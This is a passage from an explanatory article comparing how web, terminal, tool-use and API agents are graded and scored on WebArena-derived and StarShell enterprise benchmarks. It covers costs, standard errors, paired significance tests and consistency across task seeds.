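- **Questions:** they kept WebArena's comparison of the reply with a stored answer.
- **Changes to the site:** they kept WebArena's checks of the site's contents.
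- **Navigation:** they opened each target page by hand, found information that appears only there, and required the agent to report it.

For the to-do task, the navigation rule might require the title of an item on the list. The title is stronger evidence than StarShell's URL, because an agent can know GitLab's standard addresses from memory but not what is on this user's list. However, requiring a title turns a request to open a page into a request for information. The rule also fails if the list is empty, and the stored title becomes wrong if someone changes the test data.

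Not every original WebArena check of site contents can grade both browser and API agents without adaptation, though the paper describes these checks as directly usable for both. For example, WebArena's check for a new forum post starts from the last page in the agent's browser, and Baya doesn't have a browser. The grader would need another way to find the post, such as looking up the newest one by the agent's account.

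An agent passes if it satisfies any check that applies to the way it works. The browser agents in the study can pass either the adapted checks or WebArena Verified's network-trace check, while Baya can pass only the adapted ones. Accepting either one avoids failing a browser agent that opened the right page but didn't report its contents. It also gives browser agents two chances to get a false pass, so any bias in the rule favours them over Baya.

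The team excluded all 31 tasks that involve more than one site. They also dropped 42 of the remaining 623 tasks because the goal was unclear or they could not grade the result reliably. One problem was goals that ask the agent to draft a message but not submit the form. The draft exists only on the open page, so neither a database query nor a record of submitted forms would find it. Checking the page could find it, but only if the agent uses a browser.

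Removing 42 tasks left 581, and Baya with Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 476 of those (81.9%). With the 42 tasks included, its score could have ranged from 76.4% if it failed them all to 83.1% if it passed them all. Every agent's score excludes the same tasks, but including them could still change the comparison if some agents did much better on them than others.

Baya's developers also handled the start page differently from Bechard and colleagues. They give Baya the starting project's path as text along with the goal, so an instruction such as "create an issue in this project" still makes sense and the task stays closer to the original. StarShell's method also tests whether the agent can find the project, which is useful if employees will give it instructions without links.

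### Which scores are still comparable

Developers need to change little to run existing agents on WebArena Verified, which El Hattami and colleagues call "drop-in compatible". But the new scores aren't comparable with old ones, because the goals, stored answers and pass rules have all changed. The same agent can get a different score without behaving any differently.

Even two scores on WebArena Verified may cover different tasks. *Web$hell* reports results on 789 of the 812 tasks because its developers could not download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 needed. In February 2026, El Hattami and colleagues also released new containers for the websites, which are up to 92% smaller, log the agent in automatically and fix several known problems. An agent that often failed at the login page would do better on the new containers, even with the same goals and graders.

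WebArena Verified is probably the best choice for a study of web agents alone, since other researchers can regrade its recordings. A comparison that includes terminal or tool-use agents needs checks like StarShell's. Researchers who use state-based grading can keep some of the benefits of saved recordings by storing the full result of every query along with the final grade. They can then correct an expected value without restarting the platform, but cannot check a field that the original query left out.

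| Conversion | What it can grade | What it needs | What it loses | Comparability with published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena Verified | Web agents' replies, page visits and submitted forms | A structured reply and a browser recording, but no running site when grading | Agents without a recorded browser, and changes that the expected requests don't reveal | Not comparable with original WebArena scores; comparable with other WebArena Verified scores if the version and task list match |
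| StarShell | Stored records, answers and URLs from web, tool-use and terminal agents | A running platform, a reset before each task, and an account that can read the relevant data | Start pages, evidence that an agent used the interface, and later regrading unless someone saves the query results | Not comparable with WebArena or WorkArena scores |
| Baya's grading | Replies and site contents from browser and API agents | Running sites, hand-picked text for each navigation task, and a manual review of goals and answers | The 31 multi-site tasks, the 42 tasks judged unusable, and proof that an API agent opened a page | Not directly comparable with WebArena or WebArena Verified scores |

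## Reading and comparing the resulting scores

Readers can compare StarShell's scores with each other, but not with published WorkArena or WebArena scores. This table shows the share of the 729 tasks each agent completed in the main comparison by Bechard and colleagues, and the average model fees per task.

| Model | Tool-use | Web | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
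| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

With three of the models, the web and terminal agents score within about a point of each other, and both complete roughly twice as many tasks as the tool-use agent. The terminal agent costs between one-eighth and one-half as much as the web agent.

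Cost per task makes an agent that gives up early look better than it is. Dividing it by the success rate gives the cost per completed task. With Sonnet, that is $1.55 for the tool-use agent, $4.56 for the web agent and $0.77 for the terminal agent. The web agent's 1.2-point lead with Opus also looks expensive. If the difference were real, each additional completed task would cost about $230 in fees. These figures exclude the cost of hosting the platform, checking the agent's work and repairing its mistakes.

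### Why the tool-use agent falls behind

The tool-use agent had no way to complete 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks because ServiceNow's tool server lacked tools for ordering from the catalogue, reading a chart and impersonating a user, among other things. Bechard and colleagues therefore also compared the agents on the 444 tasks whose types all three could attempt.

The terminal agent led the tool-use agent by 35 to 40 points across the full set of tasks, depending on the model, but by only 15 to 22 points on the smaller set. Some tasks in the smaller set may still have been impossible for the tool-use agent, because a tool for creating incidents might accept only a few of the fields that the goal specifies.

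A second experiment replaced the agent's list of tools with a single tool that sends any request to the platform's API. This agent had no command line and no files.

| Agent | Sonnet 4.6, all tasks | Sonnet 4.6, 444 tasks | Opus 4.6, all tasks | Opus 4.6, 444 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use | 32.9% | 51.6% | 39.2% | 60.0% |
| Web | 72.2% | 69.6% | 79.9% | 78.7% |
| Terminal | 72.7% | 72.7% | 78.7% | 78.8% |
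| Single API tool | 73.5% | Not reported | 79.2% | Not reported |

The single tool did as well as the terminal and cost $0.15 per task with Sonnet and $0.25 with Opus. So most of the terminal agent's advantage comes from unrestricted access to the API, and the command line itself adds little on these tasks. It might add more on larger jobs, because a script can update 50 records in one step, while the API agent would need a separate request for each. A terminal agent can also save a long reply to a file and search it without reading all of it.

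### How large a difference has to be

The web and terminal agents have similar overall scores partly because their differences on the three platforms cancel out. This table shows the terminal agent's lead in percentage points, with a minus sign where the web agent did better.

| Model | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2 | −6.4 | 5.8 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | −1.7 | −4.8 | −1.2 |
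| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 7.6 | −10.1 | −2.5 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4 | −4.8 | 8.7 | 8.6 |

Some of these differences are probably chance. The usual measure of chance variation in a success rate *p* over *n* tasks is the standard error:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a success rate of 80% on the 330 ServiceNow tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 330), or 2.2 percentage points. At the same success rate, it is 2.9 points for GitLab, 2.8 for ERPNext and 1.5 for the whole benchmark. The measured rate should fall within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so a ServiceNow score of 80% suggests a true rate of roughly 76% to 84%.

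The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but the ServiceNow tasks consist of ten seeds for each of 33 types. An agent that can't impersonate users will fail all ten impersonation tasks. In the extreme case, where each type's seeds either all pass or all fail, the 330 tasks provide no more information than 33 would, and the standard error rises to 7.0 points. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, mentions corrections of a similar size, which make standard errors more than three times the naive ones.

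Which standard error to use depends on which tasks the score is meant to cover. A company that needs only these 33 types of task can use the smaller one. Predicting how the agent will do on other ServiceNow work requires the larger one, because the choice of task types then adds random variation too. In simulations by D'Oro and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals that allowed only for variation between runs contained the true score just 17% of the time. Also allowing for variation in the starting data raised this to 56%, and adding variation between tasks brought it to the intended 95%.

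### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Because both agents attempted the same tasks, they can be compared task by task. With Sonnet, the results on ServiceNow were:

| | Web agent passed | Web agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Terminal agent passed** | 188 | 55 |
| **Terminal agent failed** | 51 | 36 |

The 188 tasks that both agents passed and the 36 that both failed don't help to show which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the 106 that exactly one agent passed. If the agents were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that passed each of these tasks. A split at least as uneven as 55 to 51 would then happen about 77% of the time, so the terminal agent's 1.2-point lead is no evidence that it is better.

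McNemar's test is most useful when two agents mostly pass and fail the same tasks. If one agent had passed 30 tasks that the other failed, and failed 10 that the other passed, it would lead by 6.1 points. Based on the two success rates alone, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Under McNemar's test, which uses the 30-to-10 split, the figure is about 0.2%. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers who compare models publish the pairwise differences and their standard errors along with the scores. Readers can't run a paired test from published success rates alone.

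The two agents together passed 294 of the 330 tasks (89.1%), counting a task as passed if either agent succeeded. Bechard and colleagues treat this as the ceiling for a hybrid agent that can use both a terminal and a browser. Part of the increase over a single agent's score probably comes from having two attempts, since running the terminal agent twice and counting either success would also raise its score. Their hybrid agent passed 72.1% of the ServiceNow tasks with Sonnet and 83.0% with Opus.

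Repeating the runs would show how much of this is luck, but one pass through the whole comparison cost about $8,650, of which the web agents accounted for $6,115. Bechard and colleagues therefore repeated only two parts, ServiceNow with Gemini and GitLab with GPT-5.4. Scores in these repeats had a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points, so the terminal agent's 16.4-point lead in the first case and the web agent's 10.1-point lead in the second are much too large to be variation between runs. The small differences with the two Claude models on ServiceNow, which they did not rerun, could easily be due to chance.

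*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a paper on measuring changes in models' behaviour, cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The paper deals with one cause by resampling whole questions instead of individual versions of a question. The equivalent for StarShell would be to resample whole task types.

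### The chance of passing every seed

An agent that succeeds four times in five still needs somebody to check all its work, so a company would rather know which types of task it always gets right. The ten seeds give some idea of this.

Suppose an agent passes 8 of a type's 10 seeds, and someone picks 3 of the 10 at random. The first is a pass with probability 8/10. That leaves 7 passes among 9 seeds, and then 6 among 8, so the chance that all three are passes is

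8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 46.7%

In general, if the agent passes *s* of *n* seeds, the chance that *k* randomly chosen seeds all pass is

C(*s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*s*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *s*. For *k* = 5, this gives 56/252, or 22.2%. For *k* = 10 it is zero, because the ten seeds include the two that failed.

Bechard and colleagues averaged this over the ServiceNow task types. With Opus 4.6, the terminal agent's average falls from 78.7% for one seed to 59.6% for three, 50.3% for five and 40.6% for all ten. The 78.7% matches the agent's overall score only by coincidence. The 40.6% corresponds to 13 of 32 types, so the calculation seems to have left out one of the 33.

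If the agent had the same 78.7% chance on every seed of every type, it would pass all ten seeds of a type only about 9% of the time. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in certain types, which helps anyone deciding what to delegate. With Sonnet, the terminal agent averages 73.3%, only about five points lower, but it passed all ten seeds for just 9.1% of types.

The terminal agent was more consistent than the web agents when run with GPT-5.4 (45.5% against 15.2% for all ten seeds) and Gemini (33.3% against 12.1%), but less consistent when run with either Claude model.

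Ten passes out of ten don't prove that an agent is reliable. The standard error formula gives zero for this result, implying complete certainty. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and scores near 0% or 100%. When all *n* runs pass, the lower end of the 95% interval is *n* / (*n* + 1.96²). For ten runs this is 72%, so the agent could still fail more than a quarter of the time.

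The all-seeds measure also magnifies grader errors. If a grader wrongly failed 2% of correct runs at random, a perfect agent would pass all ten seeds for only about 82% of types.

### What the categories show

The next table breaks down the ServiceNow results by category, averaged over the four models. The last column gives the p-value from McNemar's test, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two agents were equally good.

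| Category | Tasks | Web | Terminal | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form creation | 50 | 67.0% | 89.0% | Under 0.001 |
| Service catalogue | 90 | 90.6% | 96.1% | 0.005 |
| List filtering | 60 | 70.0% | 76.7% | 0.072 |
| List sorting | 60 | 62.5% | 75.4% | 0.003 |
| Dashboards | 40 | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.302 |
| Knowledge base | 10 | 90.0% | 87.5% | 1.000 |
| Navigation | 10 | 52.5% | 70.0% | 0.065 |
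| Impersonation | 10 | 95.0% | 0.0% | Under 0.001 |

The terminal agent does best on forms, where it can send all the fields in one request while the web agent has to fill them in on the page. It averaged 42,000 tokens per form task, compared with the web agent's 513,000. Impersonation is the opposite case, because it depends on the browser session.

The overall ServiceNow score therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains. Averaged over the four models, the terminal agent leads by 77.1% to 70.4%. If each of the eight categories counted equally, the web agent would lead by 70.5% to 66.7%. A company should weight the categories by its own work before choosing an agent.

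Across all three platforms, Bechard and colleagues found a difference at the usual 0.05 threshold in 7 of 18 categories, with the terminal agent ahead in four and the web agent in three. But if the agents were equally good, about one of the 18 tests should cross that threshold by chance. Dividing the threshold by 18 to correct for this gives 0.0028. At that level, form creation, impersonation and GitLab's social tasks (such as following a user) still clearly show a difference, and list sorting is borderline. The tests also treat the four models' results on the same task as if they came from separate tasks, which makes the p-values too small.

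### Are the dashboard failures real?

Both agents failed about 60% of the dashboard tasks, and a faulty grader could be part of the reason.

The published results show that the grader can accept a reply for each of the four dashboard task types, since the web agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro passed at least one seed of every ServiceNow task type. The terminal agent with Gemini passed at least one seed of every type except, evidently, impersonation.

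The grader could still be wrong on particular seeds. No terminal agent passed all ten seeds of any dashboard type. This would happen if one or two seeds of each type had a wrong expected value, but also if agents often misread charts, and category averages can't distinguish the two explanations.

The individual replies could show whether the expected value or the agents were wrong. Different agents giving the same rejected answer suggests an error in the expected value, while widely varying answers suggest that the agents made mistakes. The web and terminal agents failed about 200 dashboard runs in total, so one person could check the replies against the charts in a few days.

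If half of those failures were correct replies, both agents' ServiceNow scores would rise by almost four points. The comparison between the agents would hardly change, but anyone using the scores to decide whether an agent can prepare reports would reach a different conclusion.

### How far the results extend

The tasks are short and confined to one platform, and they never last several sessions or need human approval. Bechard and colleagues also say their terminal agents couldn't reliably build an automated workflow in ServiceNow's drag-and-drop editor, and the benchmark includes no tasks of this kind.

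The tool-use results apply to the public tool servers tested, which had 7 to 83 tools. An agent with a more complete server might score much higher. ERPNext's server had the fewest tools, but they worked on almost any type of record, and the tool-use agent came closest to the other agents' scores on ERPNext.

All the authors work for ServiceNow, which sells the platform used in 330 of the tasks. They had no obvious reason to favour one kind of agent, and they published some unflattering results, such as a drop in the terminal agent's success rate on ServiceNow from 73.6% to 67.3% with Sonnet when it had access to the platform's documentation. They also wrote the prompts, and the terminal agent's prompt includes a working example of creating an incident, which could have helped it on the form tasks. The example probably made little difference overall, since the agent with the single API tool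 had no such example and scored 72.6% on ServiceNow with the same model.

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the finding about tool-use agents. It tested newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 174 tasks from TheAgentCompany, using 60 tools built specifically for these tasks, so missing tools should have mattered less. With partial credit, agents with only a command line still scored 69.4% and 67.1%, compared with 44.9% and 45.3% for agents with only the tools. With Opus, the command line also cost less, at $0.37 per task instead of $1.20. On 480 professional tasks, such as financial and legal analysis, the command line led by only 5 to 7 points, although a language model graded those tasks. The study did not test web agents.

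### Newer models

Much stronger models have replaced the four in the StarShell study, but nobody appears to have published scores for late-2026 models on its tasks. Bechard and colleagues also tested two smaller models, and the terminal agent led the web agent by about 20 points with each (46.1% vs. 25.0% with Gemma-4-31B, and 54.5% vs. 34.8% with Qwen-3.6-27B). Weaker models seem to struggle more with web pages, so the terminal agent's lead may shrink further as models improve. Its lower cost is more likely to last, because web pages contain much more text.

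The most comparable recent scores come from other benchmarks that grade the final data. The *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* lists Claude Fable 5 first with 51.1%, followed by two Gemini Flash models with just over 50%. Its SQL checks also test for policy violations and unintended side effects (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which StarShell's graders don't.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* includes newer models. Gemini 4 Neon passed 68% of the marketing tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra led in HR with 43.33%. The agents send API requests through one general tool, much like StarShell's API agent, and use a second tool to look up the available requests. These scores are lower than the 79.2% that the API agent reached with the much older Opus 4.6, but the tasks are harder. One requires the agent to choose between three customers with similar names, convert currencies at the latest rate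 and search an old email for the rules on notifying colleagues.

Small leads on this leaderboard mean as little as they do on StarShell. On the sales tasks, Gemini 4 Neon scores 58.97% and Gemini 4 Argon scores 58.12%. Those percentages fit 69 and 68 passes out of 117, a difference of one task.
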